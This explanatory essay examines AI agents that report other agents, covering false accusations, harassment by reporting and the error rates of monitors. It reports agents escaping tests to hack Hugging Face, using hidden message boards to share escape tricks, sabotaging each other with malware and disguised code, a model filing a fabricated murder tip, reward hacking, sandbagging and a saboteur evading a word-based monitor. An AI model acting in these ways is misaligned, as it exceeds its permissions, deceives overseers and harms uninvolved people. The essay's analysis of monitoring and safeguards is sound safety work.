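# False accusations and harassment when AI agents can report other AI agents

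## How one AI agent comes to report another

An AI agent is an AI system that runs on a language model and uses tools to act on someone's behalf over many steps. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* uses nearly the same definition and adds that agents work "all on their own". Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent may read a mailbox, run a program, look at the result and then send a payment. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and is responsible for its conduct.

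Some AI agents can now report other agents, which means telling someone with the power to act that another agent broke a rule. If the recipient believes the report, the accused agent may lose its tools, its reputation or its place in the system. The report may be false because the agent that filed it, the reporter, misread what it saw, was deceived, or stood to gain from the other agent's removal.

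### Why agents can see each other at all

An AI agent working alone on its operator's computer would have no other agent to report, but many agents no longer work this way. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) describes a laboratory trial in which twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file systems and the ability to run commands. Agents with these tools leave traces that others can read, and they can write to someone about what they find.

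Agents with different owners also meet on shared platforms. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, registered more than 1.5 million agents in under a week, according to Krebs on Security (2026). One of them reportedly found a bug in the forum's code and posted about it, and other agents then wrote and applied a fix. The post reported a defect without accusing any agent, and it seems to have helped without causing harm.

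Agents have also misbehaved in groups. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* described how hundreds of OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and, without instructions to do so, hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how the agents used filenames inside a software store as a hidden message board, and how one agent reasoned that it should continue because of "peers doing it". In early September 2026, researchers revealed that thousands of agents had left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) reported that the agents had used the site to swap test answers and tricks for escaping their restrictions. Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to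 Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

In cases like these, the agents on the spot know what is going on before any human does.

### From observation to restoration

A report passes through five stages: observation, report, verification, sanction and restoration. An invented case shows what happens at each.

Many firms use AI agents to book deliveries on a shared freight platform. One agent works for an importer, and another works for a haulage firm that carries medical supplies. At two in the morning, the importer's agent reads a shared activity log and notices that the haulage firm's agent has copied 4,000 customer addresses to an outside server.

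The observation is accurate but incomplete, because the log does not show that the haulier pays for a nightly backup to that server. So the first problem is that an agent can see too little. In a worse case, someone has planted false evidence where the agent was going to look.

Next the importer's agent writes to the platform's safety desk that the haulier's agent "is stealing customer data". The log recorded only that data was copied. The importer's agent inferred the theft, but its message doesn't say so. If the importer also ran lorries and wanted the same loads, its agent might have had a reason to leave that out.

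*AIs as Whistleblowers*, an essay in favour of letting AI systems report misconduct, gives an example of how an agent should handle this stage. An agent notices that someone has changed a safety test so that it skips three cases, with the note "remove flaky tests". This could be sabotage, so the agent looks further. It doesn't file a report, because it finds that two senior engineers approved the change, a ticket documents the fault, and better tests have replaced the old ones. The importer's agent can't make the same kind of check, because the backup contract is in another firm's files, which it can't open. Agents with different owners will often have this problem.

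A verifier is the model, program or person that checks a report before a sanction follows. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), investigators of such incidents need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used. A verifier who asks the haulier for its documentation will probably find the backup in minutes, whereas the accusation alone would show only how confident the accuser sounds. The records may be gone by the time the verifier asks for them. More than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, have proposed a framework under which participating companies would disclose certain agent mishaps and preserve detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Such records would be as useful to a wrongly accused agent as to its accusers.

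Suppose the safety desk believes the report. It can impose a quarantine, a temporary and reversible restriction while someone examines the facts, or it can go straight to removal, which is permanent exclusion. Here it cuts off the haulier's login at once. That is harsh if nobody has checked anything yet, and it may also stop agents that nobody reported. If the haulier runs six agents on one login, all six stop.

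On Thursday the platform learns about the backup. Returning the login is the easy part of restoration. The agent's reputation score, a running estimate of how far others can trust its conduct, may still include the accusation, and other firms' agents may have stored the accusation in their memories. The loads have gone to competitors. The simplest reason restoration fails is that nobody is assigned to do it.

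### Monitors, peers and hotlines

The importer's agent was a peer that happened to see something while doing other work. Accusations also come from monitors and through outside hotlines, and a verifier has different information to work with in each case.

A monitor is an agent or model assigned to watch others and flag misconduct. Commercial products already include monitors. The manual for MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes one policy that watches agents' traffic and flags risky behaviour for review, and another, the "Agent Kill Switch", that blocks a flagged agent's access. Because the two policies are separate, a person can review a flag before the agent is blocked. A monitor has a known owner and a fixed task, so its owner can test it on old traffic and measure how often it is wrong.

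A report from a peer agent is much harder to assess. The peer may report only once, about an agent it competes with, and on evidence that only it has seen. The platform at least knows which account filed the report and can usually check its own logs.

A hotline has neither advantage, because it takes messages from agents anywhere and its operator will often control neither the reporter's system nor the target's. In September 2026, Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported that two hotlines had opened for agents that suspect other agents of misbehaviour: agenthotline.ai and the AI Contact Hotline, created by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

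Greenblatt's hotline is for AIs only, and Greenblatt asks humans to use ordinary messages instead. Greenblatt's online profile lists the hotline's address and two public encryption keys, which anyone can use to scramble a message so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Greenblatt posts the same keys in more than one place and warns readers not to trust them if the copies differ. An agent that compares the copies can therefore be confident that it is writing to Greenblatt and that nobody in between can read the message.

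None of this protects Greenblatt from a false report. The keys do not prove that the sender is an AI, which AI it is, or that no human dictated the text. The rule against human senders is only a request. The profile contains no commitment about whether or how anyone will check an agent's allegations.

Euronews connected the two hotlines with "a series of incidents", and the news about DSEwiki was less than two weeks old at the time.

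The security vendor Enkrypt AI, by comparison, maintains a public list of agent incidents called the *Agent Incident Registry*. Each submission must include a source that the registry can fetch and a sentence that confirms what happened. Enkrypt AI sets aside submissions it cannot verify and does not count them. This rule keeps out rumours, but a hotline that adopted it would also reject most of the reports it exists to receive, because an agent that has just seen another agent break a rule can rarely cite a published account of it.

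### The case for letting peers report

The argument for taking reports from peers, even though monitors are easier to test, is roughly that watching every agent centrally takes a lot of resources and that peers see things a central monitor misses. Some of those peers will report honestly, the argument goes, so a platform that accepts their reports will catch misconduct it would otherwise have missed.

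*AIs as Whistleblowers* makes a fuller case than most, but for a narrower setting, inside AI companies. It argues that AI systems doing other work should report misconduct by humans or other AIs, and that companies should train them to do it well. In the essay's main example, an agent is speeding up a training pipeline, and nobody has asked it to look for theft. It opens a permissions file and discovers that an outside account can access unreleased models. It traces the permission change to its own user, who has also switched off the alerts, and reports the evidence without telling that user.

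The premise about cost is plausible but easy to overstate. A monitor that reads everything has to process at least as much text as the agents produce, which is expensive with a million agents. But peer reporting shifts some of that expense to users. The essay acknowledges that an agent's investigation would use the user's budget and might slow the user's task. It also grants that AI monitoring can be far more thorough than human auditing, which leaves less for whistleblowers to add. Peer reporting is still worth having as an independent second line of defence, because someone may have compromised the monitor or the team that runs it.

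Anderson gives some reason to think that peers see what monitors miss. Current monitoring follows each agent separately, and a harmful job can be split among several agents so that each part looks innocent. A hacking group did this with Anthropic's Claude in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and the company's monitoring failed. But a sub-agent that receives one harmless-looking piece of the job sees no more than the monitor does. The hidden message board is a better example of peers seeing more, since every agent that used it could read it, while OpenAI at one point cleared it away without noticing what it was. However, OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems for those tests, so the episode reveals little about what a working monitor would have missed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled largely from companies' public documents,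 warns that companies may have failed to catch, or to disclose, much more severe cases, but this doesn't show how many of those cases a peer would have caught.

The premise about honesty has the least evidence behind it. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. This is probably because an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so most of the witnesses were accomplices, which is a problem for peer reporting. However, AI models do sometimes blow the whistle unprompted. *AIs as Whistleblowers* quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the company observed such behaviour only in scenarios where an organisation was deliberately concealing serious harm. Anthropic regards the behaviour as unintended. The essay suggests that training could make it dependable, and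 calls for evaluations that would show whether it has.

The author expects AI whistleblowing to be most useful, for now, against human wrongdoers, because a company can inspect and correct a misaligned AI, at least until AIs learn to resist correction. This reasoning holds inside one company but not on a shared platform, where the importer cannot inspect the haulier's agent and often the platform can't either. The case for agents reporting other agents is therefore stronger between firms than within them, but between firms the reporter also has the least context and the most to gain from a rival's trouble.

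The essay warns that AI reporters could produce so many mistaken reports that the valid ones would be hard to find, and that bad actors could fabricate evidence or use the channel to harm colleagues. It recommends acting on AI reports as little as possible while their reliability is uncertain.

### Counting the errors, and who bears them

Describing how reliable reports are requires a few standard terms. As an invented example, suppose a platform has 1,000 agents, 20 of which have broken a rule and 60 of which have been reported.

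| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Broke no rule | 45 | 935 | 980 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The 45 innocent agents that were reported are false positives, and the 5 guilty agents that nobody reported are false negatives. The base rate is the share of all agents that are guilty, 20 in 1,000 or 2%. Precision is the share of reported agents that are guilty, 15 in 60 or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent agents that are reported, 45 in 980 or less than 5%, so a reporting system can have a low false positive rate even when three of every four agents reported are innocent.

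If the platform imposes penalties based on a flag alone, most of the harm falls on people. The haulier loses bookings and has to spend staff time proving that the flagged action was a backup. One of its customers, such as a pharmacy waiting for a delivery, may never learn why the lorry did not come, even though it had no part in the dispute. Safeguards do misfire. One of the three cases that Enkrypt AI uses to introduce its registry is an agent whose safety layer blocked the wrong thing.

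A wrong accusation also harms people who have no connection with the accused agent. If each of the 60 reports takes two hours to investigate, investigators spend 90 of the 120 hours on innocent agents. Meanwhile, the reports on the 15 guilty agents wait in the same queue, and nobody is looking for the other 5 guilty agents. If one of these 20 is copying customers' addresses to sell, the time spent investigating the haulier's backup leaves those customers exposed for longer.

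## What makes an accusation false, and when reporting becomes harassment

All 45 innocent agents in the table above count as false positives, but reports go wrong for different reasons, and the platform's response should depend on the reason. A clearer log will help if the reporter misread the old one, but a reporter that wanted the target removed will probably find something else to report.

### Five kinds of false accusation

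A reporter makes an honest mistake of fact when it reports something that did not happen but believes that it did. On the freight platform, the importer's agent might confuse two accounts with similar names and blame the haulier for copying done by another firm's agent. Anyone who rereads the log can correct the mistake.

The original report about the haulier's nightly backup was right about what happened but wrong about the intent. Rereading the log doesn't help with this kind of error, because a verifier would confirm every fact in it and might conclude that the theft was real.

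An agent can fabricate a report without having observed anything, having a target in mind or having anything to gain. Suppose a developer asks an agent to try out the platform's features. When the agent reaches the complaint form, it invents a theft because that is the sort of thing people report there. It may name the haulier only because the name was on the screen.

A planted report starts when a third party forges evidence or feeds the accusation to an agent that passes it on in good faith. The reporter's sincerity doesn't show whether the accusation is true.

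A strategic false report is one the reporter files for its own advantage, without caring whether it is true. The importer's agent wants the haulier's loads, sees an ambiguous log entry, and writes "stealing" because that word will get the login cut off. The report is strategic even if the agent doesn't know the accusation is false, as long as it is willing to file it either way.

A report can also change from one kind to another. If the safety desk shows the importer's agent the backup contract and the agent files the same accusation the next day, honest error is no longer a good explanation. In a planted report, a dishonest party misleads an honest reporter, so an investigator who asks only about the reporter will miss the dishonest party.

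### Harassment with accurate reports

Harassment by report is repeated or coordinated reporting whose purpose or effect is to burden the target, whether or not the individual reports are true. The next example, also invented, shows how true reports can be harassment.

The freight platform requires carriers' agents to confirm each delivery within ten minutes. The platform has five carriers, including the importer, which now runs its own lorries. Each carrier makes 1,200 deliveries a month and confirms 60 of them late, almost always harmlessly. The importer's agent reads all 300 late confirmations in the shared log and reports the haulier's 60 but none of the other 240.

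All 60 reports are accurate, so a verifier who checks them one at a time will uphold every one. If each takes the haulier's staff 20 minutes to answer, they lose 20 hours a month. If the platform's reputation score counts upheld reports, the haulier drops to the bottom of the list, although its conduct is as good as its competitors'. Together, the reports falsely imply that the haulier is worse than its competitors, but nobody checks that claim because no single report contains it.

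An agent that picked 60 of the 300 late confirmations at random would, on average, report 12 from each carrier, so 60 from one carrier and none from the rest is not chance. However, this comparison should include only the breaches that the reporter could see. If the importer's agent had dealt only with the haulier and never opened the shared log, the same 60 reports could have come from a fussy but impartial agent. An investigator therefore needs to know what the reporter read as well as what it filed.

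The seriousness of the breaches matters too. If the 60 reports concerned stolen medicine, the platform would want all of them, whatever the importer's reasons. A useful test is whether the platform would have acted on a late confirmation if someone with no stake had reported it.

### Suspected saboteurs in the AI Village

These categories are easier to apply on an invented platform than in real cases. In the AI Village, a project of the website AI Digest, AI agents share a group chat, and each has its own computer, internet access and lasting memory. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a contest among twelve of them while they built a role-playing game together. Each agent secretly rolled a die at the start of the day, and any that rolled a 1 became a saboteur until the next roll. Saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the game without the others noticing. The agents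 could call four meetings a day and vote a suspect out for the rest of the day, at the risk of expelling an innocent one.

On the first day, technical problems kept GPT-5 rather quiet, and the other agents became wary of it. By the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. DeepSeek claimed to have found the pattern "EGG" in the blank spaces of a script GPT-5 had written. The other agents went along with DeepSeek in a unanimous vote. GPT-5 was apologetic, though it had never been a saboteur.

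DeepSeek had little reason to suspect GPT-5 even before searching the script. Every agent rolled again on the second day, so GPT-5's silence on the first day was no evidence about its role on the second. DeepSeek seems to have chosen its suspect and then looked for evidence, and anyone who searches enough blank space for a three-letter pattern will eventually find one. The accusation is therefore hard to classify. If the spaces did form the letters, DeepSeek observed them correctly but drew the wrong inference, and if they didn't, it got a fact wrong. It may well have believed its report in both cases, but "honest mistake" is a generous description because the search was bound to turn up something that looked like evidence against GPT-5.

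Other suspicions began with incompetence. DeepSeek hallucinated a dice roll, Gemini 2.5 bungled a code review, and Claude Haiku 4.5 slipped up in the group chat. Tekofsky reports that the more capable agents could see such errors as deliberate sabotage. They were right that the errors had happened but often wrong about the intent, though Haiku did at one point announce its own sabotage plan in the chat.

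The agents caught four models that had been assigned the saboteur's role, but they also expelled an innocent agent over an egg that didn't exist. Two other saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each got an egg past them on the second try. Opus 4.6 succeeded by drawing a shape, which the agents' monitoring tools missed because they scanned for words.

This was a single informal game, and its rules encouraged suspicion. If the die had six sides, about two of the twelve agents were saboteurs each day, a base rate of roughly 17%. An agent on an ordinary platform has much less reason to suspect a quiet colleague.

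### Three agents and one server

In another experiment, described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents suspected sabotage although nobody had told them to expect saboteurs. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to translate a program on a fourth, shared machine into a different programming language. According to TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, the languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript. The program could not end up in all three, and at first no agent knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

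With every model tested, the three agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Each agent was right that something kept undoing its work but wrong about intent, because the cause was conflicting instructions that none of them had chosen.

The agents then retaliated by disabling each other's accounts, repeatedly shutting down each other's programs, and releasing malware that copied itself. Some disguised their code as another agent's, so a fourth agent investigating the damage might have accused the wrong one. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. An agent running on Claude Mythos Preview considered this and called it "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless conflict that would leave the system unusable.

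The retaliation made some false accusations true. In the first minutes, "the other agent is sabotaging me" was false. An hour later it was often accurate, because the other agent had reached the same wrong conclusion and acted on it. An investigator who checked the latest reports at that point would uphold all three, and would need the order of events to see that the conflict began with a misunderstanding.

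In 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, all three agents agreed to a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents made truces when they recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They removed their malicious code, apologised in writing and asked for a human to step in. One agent running on Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." (A daemon is a program that runs in the background.) But greater capability did not simply make agents more peaceful. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace.

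The experiment shows how readily the agents inferred hostility. They had no safety desk to complain to, so it doesn't show what they would have reported, but a reporting channel would have let them report that conclusion. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher at Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that two agents could cause a security incident "simply because neither understands the intent or authority of the other". A platform could prevent some of these accusations with little effort by letting agents see what other agents have been told to do.

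### The Philadelphia tip

The clearest documented example of a fabricated report involved no rival and no suspicion. It was a tip to the police about a murder.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" in an automated test at Anthropic. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website with a tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote "I may have information regarding this case", said it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the page contained no description of the perpetrator, and that the model left the name and contact fields empty.

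Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive. The company said "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, while Anthropic's report gives 8 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until then. They searched the website's records and found it marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that it never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, the unit that would have vetted it. Officials did not explain why the tip was marked as spam, so it's hard to know whether the filter would stop a similar tip that included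 a name and telephone number.

Anthropic and the police described the event differently. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists "submitting a sensitive form on a real website" among four categories of unintended behaviour, and calls the real-world impact of the cases found so far "minimal". The company wrote that Claude appeared to be producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, but that this view might change. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They also objected that the model had presented something it made up as information from someone who knew about a killing.

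Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since nobody has suggested why the agent would want to mislead detectives. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. That doesn't seem to fit the tip either, because nothing was blocking the model when it filled in the form for a task that called for examples.

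The police's objection doesn't depend on what the model was trying to do, because a detective would have spent the same hours on the tip either way if it had got through. The tip named nobody, but a similar made-up report on a freight platform's complaint form would probably need to name an agent, and that agent could lose its login.

### Whether an agent can accuse maliciously

A person who makes a malicious accusation usually wants to hurt someone or gain at their expense, and doesn't care whether the accusation is true. Some people would say that a language model wants nothing, so its false reports are always malfunctions and never malicious.

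The definition of a strategic false report avoids most of this dispute because it requires that the prospect of an advantage caused the report. In principle, an investigator can test this with an AI agent, though not with a human witness, by running the agent again on the same evidence with the advantage removed. If the agent no longer makes the accusation when the importer owns no lorries, the prospect of winning loads probably caused the original report.

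The conflict over the shared server suggests that agents can do what a malicious accusation requires. One agent running on Opus 4.6 wrote out a plan to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's own defences would ignore it. The agent chose a false statement as a means to an end, at another agent's expense. An agent capable of that plan is capable of a strategic false report, whatever it does or doesn't feel. (Whether agents actually file such reports when they have the chance is the subject of a later section.)

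Motives can also be mixed. In several runs, agents on Mythos 5 proposed settling the dispute with a performance contest between the three languages. The Rust agent expected Rust to win, described the idea in its reasoning as "self-serving but genuinely principled", and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It's hard to say whether the proposal was honest, even after reading the agent's reasoning.

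Some researchers are trying to make such judgements more rigorous. *Why did my model do that?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, examines cases where models blew the whistle, cheated or deceived without prompting, and where several motives were plausible. The aim is to be able to incriminate or exonerate a model.

A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, which weakens any conclusion from running it again. Published test results can also be incomplete. Anthropic had a test in which a model could frame someone for financial crimes, but did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, which later sent the Philadelphia tip. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage from Anthropic's documentation that Willison (2025) reproduced.

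An agent may also be wrong about whether its target is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. An agent in that position could invent an accusation against a company it believed was fictional. It would intend no harm, but the company would still have to answer the accusation.

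### Judging by intent or by pattern

Harassment by report can be defined by intent or by effect and pattern. Under the first definition, reporting is harassment when someone means it to burden the target. Under the second, it is harassment when the reports burden the target out of proportion to its breaches and single it out from others that committed the same ones.

The definition by intent matches ordinary ideas of blame. Intent also helps to predict what a reporter will do next, since an agent that reported the haulier in May to get its loads is likely to have the same motive in June. But an investigator on a shared platform can rarely apply this definition, because the records of the agent's reasoning belong to its operator, who competes with the target and may have ordered the reports. Even if the investigator sees the records, an agent told by the importer to report every late confirmation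 by the haulier may show only that it was following instructions.

Even complete records don't make the work easy, and a freight platform's safety desk doesn't have them. Anthropic owns both the model and the transcripts, yet it took ten weeks to notice the Philadelphia tip. Its first search for the break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million.

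A definition by effect and pattern needs only the reports, their dates and a log of comparable breaches, all of which the platform already has. The best objection is that it also covers honest reporters. A monitor assigned to watch only the haulier will report only the haulier, and a customer whose parcels keep disappearing will keep complaining. Agents that run on the same model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. When Anthropic set 30 agents to build a game, 18 of them independently chose the same name for a branch of the code. Thirty customers' agents could send near-identical complaints within minutes of each other, which would look like a campaign although nobody had organised one.

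This objection is a strong reason not to punish a reporter because of a pattern, but a much weaker reason not to protect the target. The platform can merge the 60 complaints about late confirmations into one case and keep them out of the haulier's reputation score until someone has compared the haulier with the other carriers. It can do both without accusing the importer of anything. If the haulier really is the worst offender, the comparison will show that after a short delay.

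An investigator should use effect and pattern to decide whether the target needs relief, and consider intent only if the platform may penalize the reporter. The most useful evidence of intent may be what the reporter does after a correction. Suppose the platform tells all five carriers that it doesn't act on harmless late confirmations. A fussy but fair agent will probably stop reporting them. If the importer's agent files another 60 reports the next month, all about the haulier, the investigator has good reason to ask the importer for its records.

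## How often automated accusers are wrong

The vote against GPT-5 and the made-up murder tip show that AI agents sometimes make false accusations. A platform needs to know how often this happens to decide how to handle a new report. The rate depends on how common misconduct is and how well the accuser detects it.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 agents, of which 1% misbehave. It catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 guilty agents and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Since 95 of the 590 flagged agents are guilty, the monitor's precision is about 16%.

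A monitor that catches 95% of guilty agents can still be wrong in more than half of its accusations. If there are 99 innocent agents for every guilty one, wrongly flagging just 1% of the innocent agents produces slightly more false accusations than correct ones. Most people expect a lower error rate because they take the 95% to be the share of accusations that are correct.

The same calculation works for any monitor. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of guilty agents that the monitor flags) and f the false positive rate. Among N agents, the monitor flags N × b × d guilty ones and N × (1 − b) × f innocent ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels out:

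precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given its effect. The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the flag, the odds that an agent is guilty are 1 to 99. The flag multiplies them by d/f, which is 95/5 or 19, and the resulting odds of 19 to 99 again give a probability of about 16%. The flag is strong evidence, since it makes guilt about sixteen times as likely, but guilt was very unlikely to begin with.

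To reach 90% precision, the monitor could raise at most one false flag for every nine true ones. With 95 true flags, that allows at most 10 false ones among 9,900 innocent agents, a false positive rate of about 0.1%. Catching more of the guilty agents would barely raise precision. A monitor that caught all 100 but still flagged 495 innocent ones would have a precision of 17%.

The next table gives the precision of a monitor that catches 95% of guilty agents.

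| Base rate | 5% false positive rate | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 2% | 28% | 66% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |

Few people have measured base rates outside the laboratory. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions of AI agents writing software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions, and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. If a freight platform had a similar base rate, more than two-thirds of the example monitor's flags would still be false.

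A platform could have a second monitor check each flag. If the second monitor has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 true flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, which raises precision to just under 80%. But a copy of the first monitor that reads the same log will probably make many of the same mistakes. If it makes all of them, precision stays at 16%.

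### Monitors that read agents' logs

Most of the published measurements concern reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting the way its work is scored instead of doing the work. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 10,919 agent logs to test monitors and made 7,179 of them public. People reviewed 2,690 of the 10,919 logs.

The false positive rate of this kind of monitor depends on a threshold its owner chooses. The monitor gives each log a suspicion score and flags those that reach the threshold. A lower threshold catches more cheats but also flags more innocent agents. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false positive rate of around 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

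METR's collection includes 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking and 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed were innocent. With METR's error rates, a monitor would flag about 90 of the reward hacking cases and 51 of the innocent runs, so 64% of its flags would be correct. On a platform where 1% of agents cheat, 15% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. METR warns against treating the frequencies in its collection as base rates, because staff found many of the cases by searching for suspicious runs.

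*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) repeated METR's tests with two of the original models and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure is less informative because most cases were artificial, created by telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing the instruction out of its recorded reasoning.

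OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a summary of the study, gives GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking as 98% and reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That is a precision of 40%, compared with 16% in the worked example. The auditors are hardly more accurate than the example monitor, and their precision is higher mostly because cheating is more common in the logs they review. With 98% detection and a 5% false positive rate, a ratio of 3,000 to 2,000 means that about 3.3% of the logs contain cheating. If only 1% did, the same auditors would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches.

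Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. This is less odd than it sounds. The example monitor flags 5.9% of all agents, and an owner who knows its error rates can work backwards to the base rate:

base rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f) = (5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 1%

So a monitor can be wrong about five of every six agents it flags, and its flags can still give the correct rate of misconduct for the whole platform. But the owner needs to know the false positive rate precisely, because if it were really 4.5%, the same 590 flags would mean a base rate of about 1.5%.

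False positive rates vary widely between monitoring models. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same prompt, the same threshold and up to 5,021 examples from six public collections. The false positive rate was 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 3.5% for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano, which gave high suspicion scores to many innocent responses. A higher threshold would reduce GPT-5 Nano's false positives, but it was also the worst at ranking guilty responses above innocent ones. Even a 2.2% rate is too high for accusations where misconduct is rare. If 1% of responses involved misconduct, at most 31% of accusations would be correct, even if the monitor caught every cheat.

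The four strongest models that covered all six collections were also 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two collections in which agents used tools over many turns. Those two collections most resemble the work of a freight agent. Much of the drop came from missed cheating, since the share of cheats the models caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues caution that the collections differ in several other ways, so tool use may not be the cause.

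### When honest failure looks like cheating

An innocent agent is easy to clear if it does its job well but much harder to clear if it does the job badly, because its results look wrong and its final report may be too optimistic.

Kezendirane (2026) built a test around this problem in *Hacking or Just Failing?*. An agent had to match four orders with their delivery records. It could see a score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. To label each run, a program replayed the agent's actions, undid any such manipulation in the final state, and checked whether the score fell.

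A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempted the task 60 times. It tried to cheat in 14 runs, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in 9. Kezendirane excluded the other two. Several monitors then judged the runs.

| Monitor | Cheating runs caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 |
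| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second prompt | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |

Rewording the prompt reduced the small monitor's false alarms only by making it miss more cheating. A more capable model did better at both together. Extra evidence didn't help the small monitor either. Under the first prompt, its false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20 when it also received a breakdown of what each action had changed.

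The two fixed rules beat every model, but they covered only the two known ways of cheating. Kezendirane also tested a third, which neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned, in which the agent raised its score by adding easy, irrelevant orders to its list. Gemini usually described this accurately but never flagged it. The small monitor, given the full log, flagged all 25 new examples and none of 25 honest look-alikes, but its explanations described things that had not happened, such as the agent removing required orders. A platform that checked only the verdicts would count these as 25 correct accusations. The accused agent's operator would get a charge that the log disproves, and might well win an appeal even though the agent had cheated.

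### How low the false positive rate can go

Monitors seem to do best when they check something definite. The detector in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) looks mainly for correct answers that appear neither in the output of the agent's code nor in anything the agent read, which suggests that the agent never did the work. A manual check of all 63 cheating verdicts on two models found every one correct. In a separate test with planted answers, the detector flagged 36 of 38 that had no source and 2 of 45 that the agent's code had produced, a false positive rate of about 4%. The perfect record on the 63 verdicts may therefore be partly due to how common cheating was, since one of the two models cheated on half of its 97 tasks.

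Training a detector on labelled examples also helps. In *hacktrace* (2026), trained detectors caught 91% to 98% of the shortcuts that models took while writing code, at a false positive rate of 1%. An untrained detector caught 68%. An independent annotator checked 305 of the labels and disagreed with nine. Five of those nine concerned edits to a test file that the annotator did not regard as shortcuts, so some apparent false positives are disputes about what the rule forbids.

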